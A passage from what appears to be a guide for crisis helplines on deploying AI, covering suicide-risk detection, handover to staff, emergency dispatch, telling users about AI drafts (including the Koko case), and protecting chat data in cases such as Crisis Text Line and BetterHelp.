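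Trained people also miss risk. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison on predicting suicide plans in which GPT-4 identified 62% of true cases and clinicians identified 53%. The clinicians' positive predictions were right more often, 70% of the time compared with 60% for GPT-4.

How researchers choose their cases also affects what a service can learn from a comparison. Thomas and colleagues designed their own study to have four trained counsellors rate 100 chat histories from krisenchat, a German crisis text line for young people, with 25 from each of four risk levels. This gives enough cases to compare a model with the counsellors at each level, but a live service's users won't be spread so evenly. The service would have to recalculate the share of alarms that are true, using its own base rate.

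*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't report sensitivity and specificity at clinically relevant thresholds. A commissioner should ask for both, measured at the threshold the vendor will use and on conversations like the service's own.

Standard questionnaires have limits too. Ma and colleagues cite a systematic review that found none accurate enough to use on its own. A model is therefore best used to prompt a person to ask about suicide, and its output should never be a reason not to ask. A helper tool can mark a worrying message, but it shouldn't label the others "low risk", because a busy volunteer may then skip the question.

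### From the alarm to a person

The table shows a handover for each arrangement. The times are suggestions for a service with staff on duty, and each service should test whether it can meet them.

| Step | Helper tool | Direct chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The volunteer notices a sign of risk, or the software marks it | The software marks it, or the user asks for a person |
| Who sees it | The volunteer and the supervisor on duty, at the same time | The staff member on duty |
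| How fast | The volunteer replies at once; the supervisor opens the chat within a minute | The chatbot replies at once; a person joins within two minutes |
| What the user is told | The volunteer asks about suicide and says that a supervisor is joining | The chatbot asks about suicide and says who is joining, when, and what they can read |
| If nobody answers | The software alerts a second supervisor; the volunteer stays and can call emergency services under a written rule | The software alerts a second person; the chatbot admits the delay, gives the number of a staffed line and stays in the conversation |

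The last row matters most at night. If nobody answers an alert in the helper arrangement, the woman still has a volunteer who can keep talking and ask where she is. In the direct arrangement, she is left with the chatbot, and the operator can't send anyone to her if it has only her email address.

The software should repeat an alert until a named person accepts it. If it sends the same alert to five people at once, each may assume that another has responded. The person who accepts the alert should see the user's exact words, the questions already asked and any location given, so that the user doesn't have to start again.

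A chatbot can detect suicide risk correctly and still reply in a harmful way. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd (2025) used assessments from 43 practising therapists and trainees to study one open-source model. Judd warns that chatbots that withdraw from a conversation when a user expresses risk may discourage the user from seeking further help or make them feel abandoned. The chatbot that Vowels and colleagues built shows contact details and ends the conversation once it clearly establishes a risk. In a live service, it would be safer to keep the conversation open until a person has joined.

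When an AI tool drafts replies for a volunteer, the volunteer should ask about suicide without waiting for a draft. The question is short enough to type, and counsellors in India disagreed about how useful drafts were in the most serious cases.

### Five routes to help

| Route | What has to happen | Main advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed hotline number | The user calls | Cheap, and leaves the choice to the user | The user doesn't call |
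| Live transfer | A counsellor at the other service accepts before the current conversation ends | The user doesn't have to start again alone | The other service has a queue, or the connection drops |
| Trusted contact | Someone the user has named sees a message and responds | The contact knows the user | The user never named anyone, or the contact is asleep or part of the problem |
| Supervisor alert | A trained person on duty opens the chat | Fast, and the supervisor can read what led to the alarm | Nobody is on duty, or there are too many false alarms |
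| Emergency dispatch | The service knows where the user is and a crew reaches them | Someone can physically intervene | The crew goes to the wrong place, arrives too late or frightens the user |

The evidence suggests that people rarely follow referrals to crisis lines. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that these lines reduce immediate risk for people who call them. But few people call when a number appears out of context, and referrals on search pages have done little to increase calls. In their own survey, nobody reported contacting a helpline.

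Neither finding gives a reliable rate for chatbots, because a search page isn't a conversation and the survey was small. Still, an operator shouldn't count showing a helpline number as a completed handover. It should measure how many users tap the number and, if the helpline agrees, how many get through.

Ajmani and colleagues propose that a responsible chatbot should help the user prepare to take a positive step while reducing the danger of a harmful one. It could explain what happens when someone calls a crisis line, or help the user write the first sentence of a text to a friend. These small steps address the fear of being judged or being a burden, which led many respondents to a chatbot.

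OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature for ChatGPT does some of this. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that when the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT encourages the user to reach out to the contact and suggests ways to begin. If trained reviewers then confirm the concern, the contact receives an email, text message or app notification. The message says the user "may be going through a difficult time", according to Engadget, and asks the contact to check in. It links to expert advice on handling the conversation.

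Human review is a sensible protection against false alarms, but even OpenAI's one-hour target may be too slow in an immediate crisis. The announcement also describes no further step if the contact doesn't respond. For example, if the woman at one o'clock had named her sister as her contact, the message would have gone to someone who wasn't answering her phone.

People also have to know the feature exists. In September 2026, NPR reported that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a prompt about it. A colleague who opened a new account didn't get one either. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, it first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature doesn't work in voice mode, though OpenAI is working to add it. OpenAI reports "good adoption" but has published no figures.

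Experts who spoke to NPR saw some promise in the idea. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would ideally offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which may stop them naming anyone. She wants to see research on the feature's effects before she believes it is saving lives.

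A service with its own staff should alert a supervisor first. An alert takes little time, doesn't depend on the user making a call, and lets a trained person check the alarm before anyone else learns of it. The supervisor can then arrange a live transfer or contact someone the user chooses. Displaying a phone number is a useful backup, but if a service offers nothing else, the user has to make the call.

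### Sending help without the user's agreement

The hardest decision is whether to send police or an ambulance to someone who doesn't want them. OpenAI's policy in August 2025 was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that it "may be very reasonable for us to call authorities" when a young person is seriously discussing suicide and the parents can't be reached. ConsumerAffairs reported that the company had not made a final decision, or settled which authorities it would call and what would trigger a call.

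Opponents of unwanted police visits argue that they can make a crisis worse. Officers may frighten someone who is already desperate, and the visit may end in force or involuntary hospitalization. People who have had bad experiences with the police have particular reason to fear these visits. Someone who feels betrayed by a helpline may not contact one again.

Those who favour intervention reply that death is irreversible, while a service can apologise for an unwanted visit and try to rebuild trust. A suicidal crisis may also pass, so keeping someone alive through one night can give them the chance to accept help later. The parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib blame OpenAI for alerting nobody before he died, and do not think protecting a child's privacy was a reason to stay silent.

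The two sides are partly arguing about different cases, since the objection is strongest when software acts on uncertain signs and the reply is strongest when a person has confirmed immediate danger. If the general chatbot dispatched crews automatically using the hypothetical detector, it would send them to 37 people who were not at risk for every one who was. Even on the helpline, nearly a quarter of the visits would be unnecessary, and many of the others would be to people who had suicidal thoughts but were in no immediate danger.

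Software should never dispatch emergency services by itself. A supervisor should first ask about immediate danger and try to agree on a plan with the user, such as moving to a safer place or letting a friend come over. If the user is in immediate danger and can't or won't agree, the supervisor should call an ambulance or, where available, a mental-health crisis team, and the police only if nobody else can reach the user in time. The supervisor should normally tell the user that help is coming, unless saying so would increase the danger.

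Critics also worry that people who know about alarms will hide their suicidal thoughts. Suppose a third of at-risk users stop writing openly because they fear a police visit. A detector that catches 90% of the rest would then catch only 60% of all at-risk users. Those who hide their thoughts would also lose the chance to talk about them, which may be the main reason they contacted the service.

Supporters of intervention can answer that people hid suicidal thoughts long before software was used to detect them, and that a service without alerts can't help those who do speak openly. They can also argue that clear rules reduce the fear. Users have less reason to stay silent if they know that the police might be called only when there is immediate danger, not whenever someone mentions suicidal thoughts.

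Some people want an alarm if they can choose who receives it. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR about focus groups of peer-support group members who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. They liked the idea of naming a trusted contact in advance, while thinking clearly. They already valued support from other people, so their view may not be typical, but it suggests that some of the fear is about who will come and who made that decision. A service can let users make both choices before a crisis.

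None of the studies described here measured whether users say less about suicide once they know what an alarm can lead to. A service could get some idea by comparing how often users mention suicidal thoughts before and after it announces a new policy on alarms. A drop wouldn't prove that users were hiding these thoughts, because the policy might also change who contacts the service. Asking former users whether they had held anything back, and why, would help tell these explanations apart.

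## Telling users about the AI and asking their consent

Users can judge what to reveal only if they know who or what is reading their messages. Depending on how it uses AI, a service may have to tell them that they are talking to a machine, that a person is writing with a model's help, or that a model reads or summarises the chat.

A direct chatbot is easy to describe, because the same statement is true of every message. Software that screens chats for risk or writes summaries needs a sentence or two on what it does and who sees the results. A helper who uses AI drafts is much harder to describe. In a single chat, a volunteer may type one reply unaided, reword a draft for the next and send a third exactly as the model wrote it. "You're talking to a person" is true throughout, but the user still won't know where the words came from. Some users will care, because they take a kind message as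 a sign that someone has stopped to think about them.

### What Koko told its users

Koko, a non-profit peer-support service, faced this problem publicly. On 6 January 2023, its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter the results of an experiment in which Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to provide mental health support to about 4,000 people.

On the chat platform Discord, Koko's bot asked people what was troubling them and passed their answers anonymously to another user, who could send back a short message. During the experiment, the person replying could write alone or choose an option called "With Koko", which drafted a reply they could send, edit or discard. The AI was therefore a tool for helpers rather than a chatbot that spoke to users directly. Morris put the number of messages at about 30,000. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* reports that Koko offered drafts for 30,000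 posts and helpers accepted about half the time, so the model's words may have appeared in closer to 15,000 messages.

Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher, and response times halved. Morris gave no average ratings, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Helpers also chose when to use a draft, so the assisted and unassisted messages may have differed in other ways.

Every assisted message came with a note that Koko Bot had helped, according to Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023). Morris told Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) that the note read "written in collaboration with kokobot" and that Koko introduced the idea when people joined. But Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reports that users do not appear to have received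 any advance warning. The note was also easy to misunderstand. Koko Bot already guided everyone through the service, and the service's introduction on Discord promised "real people who truly get you", so a recipient could have thought the bot had only delivered the message.

In his thread, Morris explained why he ended the experiment: "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." Many readers thought he meant that users had changed their minds. He later told Gizmodo (*A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*) that "people" meant himself and his team, who had stopped after a few days because the messages felt sterile. If so, the experiment is not evidence of how users react to disclosure, though people often cite it as such.

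Morris and his critics also disagreed about consent. He argued that everyone consents in order to use Koko, that the drafts added no risk, and that Koko collected no identifying information, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023). He believed a university would have exempted such a study from consent rules. He also called the feature "opt-in", but the helpers opted in, while recipients could only decide whether to read a message that already contained the model's words.

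Bioethicist Arthur Caplan called using AI without informing users "grossly unethical" and said an ethics committee needs to closely review experiments with people who have a mental illness. Psychologist John Grohol (2023), in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, objected that the note was cryptic and gave no clear way to opt out. Some critics said Koko had broken the law. Edwards, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, at first reported that US rules forbade such research without consent. He later corrected this because the rule he had cited covers only federal research.

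The critics have the stronger ethical argument, even if Koko broke no law. Someone who agreed to hear from "real people" had not agreed to receive a message drafted by a model. Koko responded that its clinical advisory board would discuss ethics approval for future work.

### When clients ask "Are you an AI?"

Some users suspect AI even when a person writes every word. Shah and colleagues analysed 75,777 Indian helpline conversations from the end of May 2024 to March 2025, all held by trained counsellors without AI assistance. The client suspected AI in 1,157 of them, or 1.5%.

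The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. The March figure calls for some caution because the hotline in the study of model-written drafts, apparently the same one, introduced its tool that month. Some counsellors may also have used AI secretly, and some clients may have been reacting to the automated messages that open many chats.

Of the suspicious clients, 250 (21.5%) said they wanted a human and two (0.2%) said they wanted AI. Most of the others expressed no clear preference. One client asked to end the session, saying they already had ChatGPT for comforting words.

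Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of the suspicious conversations, compared with 16% of all conversations. The suspicious conversations may simply have been longer, leaving more time for both subjects, but the question clearly doesn't come only from people with minor worries. Nearly half the time, the counsellor didn't seem to have done anything to prompt it. Otherwise, clients tended to ask after a counsellor had left a question unanswered, sent repetitive or impersonal replies, or taken a long time to respond. AI drafts could shorten the delays but make the replies more repetitive.

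Counsellors either reassured the client that they were human or avoided the question:

| What the client did next | After reassurance (975 conversations) | After avoidance (182 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Became less suspicious | 54.8% | 0% |
| Dropped the subject | 27.6% | 47.8% |
| Kept asking | 13.2% | 16.5% |
| Ended the conversation | 3.4% | 31.3% |
| Became hostile | 1.0% | 4.4% |

Clients were about nine times as likely to leave after an evasive reply. This doesn't prove that the evasion drove them away, since counsellors who avoided this question may have handled the rest of the chat badly too. Human raters also agreed only moderately on how clients had reacted. Still, the difference is large enough for helplines to take seriously, and a direct answer takes only a few seconds.

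One counsellor wrote, "I assure you; this is not ai!" **Once a service introduces AI-drafted replies, its helpers can no longer say this with complete honesty.** A client who later learned about the drafts would have good reason to doubt everything else the helper said. The helper could instead say: "I'm a person, and I'm reading everything you write. A program sometimes suggests replies, and I decide what to send. I can turn it off if you'd like."

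Nobody has shown that this answer works as well as a flat denial. A service that introduces drafts should therefore record how often clients ask and what they do after hearing the answer.

### What an AI label does to a supportive message

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues report nine studies with 6,282 participants. They showed people replies written by AI and told some of them that a human had written the replies. People found the same kind of reply more empathetic when they thought a person had written it.

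Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* also reports that some participants would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately, though someone in a crisis may not be able to wait. Participants also valued a "human" reply less if they suspected AI had helped write or edit it, which is more relevant to helper tools. The suspicion may not have caused the lower value, though, because people who disliked a reply may have been quicker to suspect AI.

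A label saying who wrote a message can have a small effect. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2023 survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. Each member read invented exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer, in which the reply was labeled as coming from a computer, labeled as coming from a clinician, or not labeled.

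On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for replies written by GPT-3.5 than for clinicians' replies. A notice naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with one naming a clinician. The researchers found no sign that the two effects depended on each other. If the effects add up, an AI-written reply with an honest notice would still score about 0.17 points higher than a clinician's. The effect of the notice didn't clearly vary with the seriousness of the subject, but that finding may not apply to conversations with someone who may be suicidal, which differ from a letter about a scan.

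*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found that participants rated relationship advice from AI higher than advice from people, and that labels naming the author as AI or human had no effect on the ratings. But 31% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may not have taken in the label.

People may prefer a human when they have the choice. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI", each with a real reply from that source. Across four studies, they chose humans more often but rated the AI replies higher when they chose AI. Most of the situations were imaginary, and people who picked the AI card may already have liked AI. A service therefore can't rely on high ratings instead of asking users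 what they want.

Users who aren't told who wrote a message may not assume that a person did. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, which tested AI-written messages about public policy, only 39% of readers who saw no label thought a person was the author, while 31% thought it was AI and the rest were unsure. Services whose volunteers write every word themselves may therefore benefit from labeling their messages as human-written.

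These experiments mostly compared the labels "human" and "AI", so they give little direct guidance on the label a drafting tool needs, which should say that a person wrote the message with a model's help. None of them tested notices on people in crisis.

### How much to say in a crisis

The case for full disclosure is that users may decide differently if they know where a message comes from. Neville cites an Australian survey about Lifeline, a crisis service, in which about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use it if they knew it relied on automated technology. Not telling users takes that choice away from them. Cavalier and colleagues add that patients already have less power than clinicians, and that hiding how a reply was produced makes this imbalance worse. Users who find out later may also stop trusting the service, or may not come back when they next need help.

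The same survey also provides the best argument for caution. If a notice put off even a small share of callers, some people at risk might end up talking to nobody or to a general chatbot. Neville, who favours disclosure, acknowledges that people in crisis may be unable to read or understand terms of service. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that a bare notice means little to patients and a full explanation may overwhelm them. Three paragraphs about language models would make it harder for the woman who wrote at one in the morning to get a reply.

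These are good reasons to keep the notice short, but not to leave it out. Two or three sentences can cover who is speaking, what the software does and how to refuse it, with a link to the details. A service can also count how many people leave at the notice and, if many do, test a clearer version. It should not make users read the notice before they get urgent help.

### Four ways to tell users and ask them

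| Form | Main advantage | How it fails | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent at entry | The user knows before revealing anything | People click "agree" without reading | A few facts that apply to the whole chat |
| Standing label | It stays visible, including to users who return after a break | Users stop noticing it, or don't understand it | Every direct chatbot; beside the helper's name where drafts are in use |
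| Answer on request | It gives the information when the user wants it | Most users never ask | A backup, with a truthful answer that helpers have practised |
| Choice of human or AI | The user can refuse | Nobody is available, or the wait is too long | Any service with staff on duty |

Answering users who ask about the AI is not enough by itself, because only 1.5% of conversations in the Indian study involved any suspicion. A drafting tool also needs the first two forms of disclosure and a volunteer who can turn the drafts off when the user objects, which is easy to offer because the volunteer is already there. With a direct chatbot, users have a real choice only if a person is available and the service gives an honest estimate of the wait.

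A service should ask for consent only where the user can say no. It may decide that every chat must go through risk screening, because volunteers could otherwise miss an emergency. In that case it should tell users about the screening plainly, without a box that they have to tick. An experiment on users needs separate consent and an independent ethics review, whatever the local law requires. (Legal duties to disclose AI or obtain written consent belong to "Meeting the legal rules", and consent to reuse conversations belongs to "Protecting what users disclose".)

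Some helplines promise to use no AI in conversations. Neville cites Trans Lifeline, which states that its support is always human-led and not shaped by machine learning. A promise like this is easy to understand, but it holds only if volunteers don't use ChatGPT unofficially.

### Two sample notices

The first notice is for a volunteer chat service with a drafting tool:

> You're chatting with a trained volunteer. A computer program suggests replies, and the volunteer decides what to send. The program also checks the chat for signs of danger and can alert a supervisor, who may read it. You can ask us to turn off the suggestions at any time without losing your place. If you're in immediate danger, call [emergency number].

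The second is for a direct chatbot with staff on duty:

> You're chatting with a computer program, not a person. Nobody checks its replies before you see them, and they may be wrong. If the program finds signs that you're in danger, it alerts our staff, who can read this chat and join it. It can miss those signs. To talk to a person, type PERSON. The wait is about [number] minutes. If you're in immediate danger, call [emergency number].

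The first notice uses the phrase "suggests replies" rather than "helps with wording" because some volunteers may send a complete AI draft unchanged. A service that gives volunteers only hints could use the milder phrase. Both notices would need to change if the software did more, such as writing a summary for the next volunteer.

A service should test whether people understand its AI notice, not just which wording they prefer. When Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five notices, the one most often ranked first was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Patients may find this reassuring partly because it doesn't reveal how much the tools wrote. To test understanding, the service can show its notice to former users for a few seconds, then ask who writes the messages, who can read the chat and how to refuse the AI. If many of them can't answer,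 the service should rewrite the notice before launch.

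## Protecting what users disclose

A notice about who can read a chat is accurate only if the service's operator knows where each message goes. Suppose the woman who can't sleep writes, "Nobody would notice if I wasn't here." Several organisations may soon hold a copy of that message, and she has probably heard of only one or two of them.

### Where one sentence goes

| Who may hold a copy | Helpline with a helper tool | Direct chatbot |
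|---|---|---|
| The user's device | Yes, until she deletes the chat | Yes, or anyone holding her phone can open the app and read it |
| A messaging service | WhatsApp or a similar service, if she used one | Usually none, if she uses the operator's own app |
| The organisation running the service | The helpline | The chatbot's operator |
| The helper | The volunteer, often on a home computer | None |
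| The model supplier | Yes, and perhaps a separate company that built the tool | The operator itself (as with ChatGPT) or a separate supplier |
| Monitoring staff | The supervisor on duty | Reviewers who read flagged chats |
| Courts and police | Through any of the above | Through any of the above |

Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy*, updated in April 2026, warns that when someone writes to the helpline through WhatsApp, both Crisis Text Line and WhatsApp may have access to the information. Even without AI, a messaging company, a helpline, a volunteer and a supervisor may all hold the message. A helper tool adds a model supplier and perhaps a software vendor. It can therefore spread a disclosure more widely than a direct chatbot such as ChatGPT, where only OpenAI would receive the message. But OpenAI may hold months of a person's conversations under one account, while the volunteer sees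 only the current one.

A helper tool usually sends the model's supplier the same words repeatedly, because it sends the whole chat so far each time the volunteer requests a suggestion. If the volunteer makes ten requests after the user writes a sentence, the supplier receives that sentence ten times. Drafts that the volunteer discards may also repeat it.

### When a volunteer pastes a chat into ChatGPT

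When a volunteer pastes part of a chat into ChatGPT, as one of Neville's interviewees did, the helpline has no contract covering the volunteer's personal account and no record of what went into it. If the user later asks the helpline to delete her data, it will delete its own copy and tell her that her messages are gone, unaware that some may remain in the volunteer's account.

Banning unsanctioned AI use doesn't guarantee that volunteers will comply. The Vandrevala Foundation's helpline prohibits it during chats, and Shah and colleagues expect violations to be rare but couldn't rule them out. Software that blocks copying from the chat window helps a little, but a volunteer can still retype a message or photograph the screen.

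Volunteers who paste chats into unapproved AI tools are usually trying to write a better reply, so the most useful response is to give them an approved tool or a supervisor who answers quickly. Training should include an example of a chat that still identifies someone after the names are removed. A volunteer who has already pasted a chat should be able to report it without being automatically dismissed. The supervisor can then help delete the chat and check whether the supplier can train its models on conversations from that account.

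### What each protection leaves exposed

| Protection | What it does | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Nobody can leak an address the service never requested | Anything the user mentions anyway |
| Removing names | Makes casual recognition less likely | The story itself |
| A local model, run on the helpline's own computers | Keeps chats away from an outside model supplier | The helpline's copy, which it has to secure itself |
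| A contract that forbids training | Stops the supplier improving its models with the chats | Chats in the supplier's logs |
| Zero retention, under which the supplier stores neither messages nor replies | Leaves nothing at the supplier for a thief or court to obtain later | Every copy held elsewhere |
| Encryption | Makes stolen disks and intercepted messages unreadable | Anything an authorised account can open |
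| Access logs | Record who opened a chat | Everything, if nobody reads the logs |
| Deletion | Ends the risk from that copy | Backups, copies already shared and the user's phone |

Removing names protects users less than people often assume. Suppose a chat shows that the user is a 24-year-old woman who lives in a certain town of 100,000 people, is training as a nurse and has a twin. The town might have 700 women her age. If one in 50 of them is a student nurse, 14 remain, and if one in 30 people is a twin, she is probably the only one who fits the description. Her classmates would recognise her. Software can find names and phone numbers fairly reliably, but it can't remove her story without also removing what the volunteer needs to know.

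A company that promises not to train on users' data may still store it. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but it normally keeps what they send through its programming interface (API) in logs for up to 30 days. It keeps no such logs for customers with a zero-retention agreement, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). A commissioner should therefore ask for written promises of both no training and zero retention, and check that they cover the exact features the tool uses.

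When Tech Matters developed its summary tool, it included only helplines that had opted in, removed identifying details before any experiments and used OpenAI's models with zero data retention. It also plans to test models hosted entirely on its own infrastructure. With a local model, one fewer outside party would handle the data, but a small charity with no security staff may protect its own server less well than a large supplier would. The charity would also have to repeat its safety tests, since a model small enough to run locally may give worse suggestions.

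### Crisis Text Line and Loris

In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had shared users' conversations with Loris, a for-profit spin-off, after removing identifying details. The helpline's founder had started Loris, and the helpline owned a significant share of it.

In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, danah boyd (2022), one of the helpline's founding directors, explains how the board reached this decision. The charity needed income, and companies wanted to train their staff to handle difficult conversations. The board had refused to sell the data outright, but let Loris use it to build training models under controls like those for academic researchers. Some directors hoped the company would help pay for the crisis line. boyd voted in favour, hoping more people would learn counsellors' skills. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*,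 Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer-service agents judge the mood of a chat.

Crisis Text Line argued that it had shared nothing that identified anyone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, replied that commercial use of such messages crosses an ethical line however thoroughly the charity anonymises them. The helpline had also cited praise from EPIC. The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022) reports EPIC's response that its comments came from a discussion about sharing data with academics, and that it had never reviewed the helpline's systems. Commissioners who see such an endorsement should ask what the endorser tested.

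Users had agreed to the sharing in the terms of service, but boyd had always assumed that nobody in crisis would read them. She still defends using chats to train counsellors and to decide who needs an answer first, even without explicit consent, because both help later users. But she also voted for Loris because she wanted to help others, and she now regrets that vote, so wanting to help is too loose a test. A stricter test is whether users would be surprised to learn how the service had used their words. Most people would expect a supervisor to learn from a chat, but very few would expect a customer-service company to do so.

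Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement within days. It announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that it had asked Loris to delete the data and had put a plain summary at the top of its terms. It added that Loris had not accessed any data since early 2020.

Crisis Text Line's current policy still lets it share non-identifiable data with third parties "for any reason" and keep it indefinitely. It can't recall anonymised data it has already shared. This doesn't mean it has made another deal like the one with Loris, but a new helpline should write a narrower policy that lists the permitted purposes and requires a new decision for any other purpose.

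### BetterHelp

A counselling service can expose its users without sharing transcripts of their sessions. BetterHelp, which sells online counselling, asked people about subjects such as depression, suicidal thoughts and medication before matching them with a counsellor, and promised to keep the answers private. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had given email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. In one example, BetterHelp used people's email addresses and the fact that they had been in therapy before so that Facebook could find similar people to show its ads to.

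BetterHelp settled for $7.8 million but maintains that it never shared members' names or clinical data from therapy sessions. Even if that is true, an email address on a list of therapy customers reveals something about its owner's health.

The final order bans BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising and requires it to get express consent before disclosing personal information to certain third parties. According to the FTC, the company also had to limit how long it keeps users' data and tell those who had received the data to delete it. In the second round of refunds, the FTC reports, more than 534,000 people shared just over $2.6 million, or about $5 each.

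A helpline can accidentally make the same mistake by installing an advertising or analytics tracker on the page where people start a chat. The company that runs the tracker may learn who opened the page even if it never sees a message. The simplest fix is to keep outside trackers off any page that a person in distress might use.

### Chatbot conversations in court since 2025

On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the logs as evidence in a copyright case unrelated to mental health. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) notes that the order applied even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

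The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. If a helpline used the standard API that summer and deleted its own copy of a chat, OpenAI still had to keep its copy. If a volunteer pasted an excerpt into a personal ChatGPT account and deleted it the same evening, OpenAI had to keep that too.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. In its October update, the company said it still stored a limited set of user data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the data OpenAI must still keep excludes anything from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

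A separate order required OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversation logs from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025). A district judge upheld the order in January 2026, and OpenAI has complied. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes removing or masking personal details and limiting what the publishers can copy or print. In March, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

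Those logs are a bulk sample without names, but some litigants have obtained the conversations of one known person. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), a Washington Post investigation, found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. In one, a teenage boy had sued social media companies over addiction and mental-health problems. The companies' lawyers put his private conversations with ChatGPT, including a question about his father, into the public record. He later settled with three of the companies and dropped his case against the fourth. His lawyer says the logs didn't affect the outcome, but other people who have been harmed may now hesitate to sue.

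Many of the transcripts came from people's own phones and computers, as the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* points out, so zero retention at the supplier would not have protected them. Companies also contact the police themselves, as OpenAI does over imminent threats to others. In October 2026, prosecutors in Florida charged a woman after Anthropic's software flagged her conversations and the company alerted police. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* reports that she had used Claude as a diary without realising that staff could read it.

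In February 2026, a federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants conversations with AI to be protected like those with doctors and lawyers. Laura Abelson, a law professor who specialises in evidence, told the Post that courts are very unlikely to grant such protection without new legislation.

Confiding in a volunteer doesn't guarantee secrecy either. US federal courts protect what patients tell licensed psychotherapists, but protection for what people tell volunteers depends on state law and the volunteer's role. Crisis Text Line's policy allows it to disclose identifying information in response to a subpoena or court order.

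### Deleting chats or keeping the evidence

Deleting a transcript that could embarrass a user in court may also destroy the only proof that a chatbot harmed her. The families suing OpenAI rely on chat logs, and auditors of a helper tool need the model's drafts as well as the messages helpers sent. Deletion is a greater problem with chatbots that speak to users directly. A volunteer may remember a disturbing chat after the service has deleted it, but if nobody else read a user's conversation with a chatbot, her memory may be the only evidence left.

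A service can reduce this conflict by deleting ordinary chats quickly and keeping those that involve a serious incident or complaint. Suppose a helpline has 20,000 chats a year. If it keeps every transcript for seven years, the longest Crisis Text Line keeps identifiable data, it will eventually hold 140,000 that a hacker could steal. If it instead deletes ordinary chats after 90 days and keeps the 2% that involve an incident for three years, it will hold about 6,000.

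The drawback of deleting transcripts is that some harm comes to light only after they are gone. A family may find a helpline's number on a relative's phone six months after the death, for example. The helpline can keep a short safety record for longer than the transcript, with the time of each alert, who responded and which model was in use. This record would show whether staff responded to an alert, but not whether they responded well.

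The helpline has to set these periods before anything goes wrong, because deleting a transcript after a death looks like destroying evidence and may amount to it. Once the helpline can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it usually has to stop deleting anything relevant, including records its suppliers hold for it. Katten suggests that anyone who can log in and retrieve a chat history probably controls it for legal purposes. By that reasoning, a court could require a volunteer to produce a chat from a personal ChatGPT account.

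### When health-privacy law applies

Whether HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, protects information depends more on who holds it than on how sensitive it is. The law covers health insurers, clearinghouses that process claims, and healthcare providers that send insurance claims or certain other transactions electronically. It also covers companies that handle patient information for them, called business associates.

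A general chatbot usually falls outside HIPAA because the user enters the information herself and the company isn't acting for her doctor. Many volunteer helplines also fall outside it because they don't bill insurers. If a clinic that bills insurers offered its patients the same chatbot, HIPAA would normally apply, and the clinic would need a business associate agreement with the vendor. Shah and colleagues had such an agreement, along with zero retention, when they sent Indian helpline chats to a model. The agreement is useful, but signing one doesn't by itself bring a helpline under HIPAA. Nor does a vendor's claim to be "HIPAA-compliant" mean the law protects a particular user.

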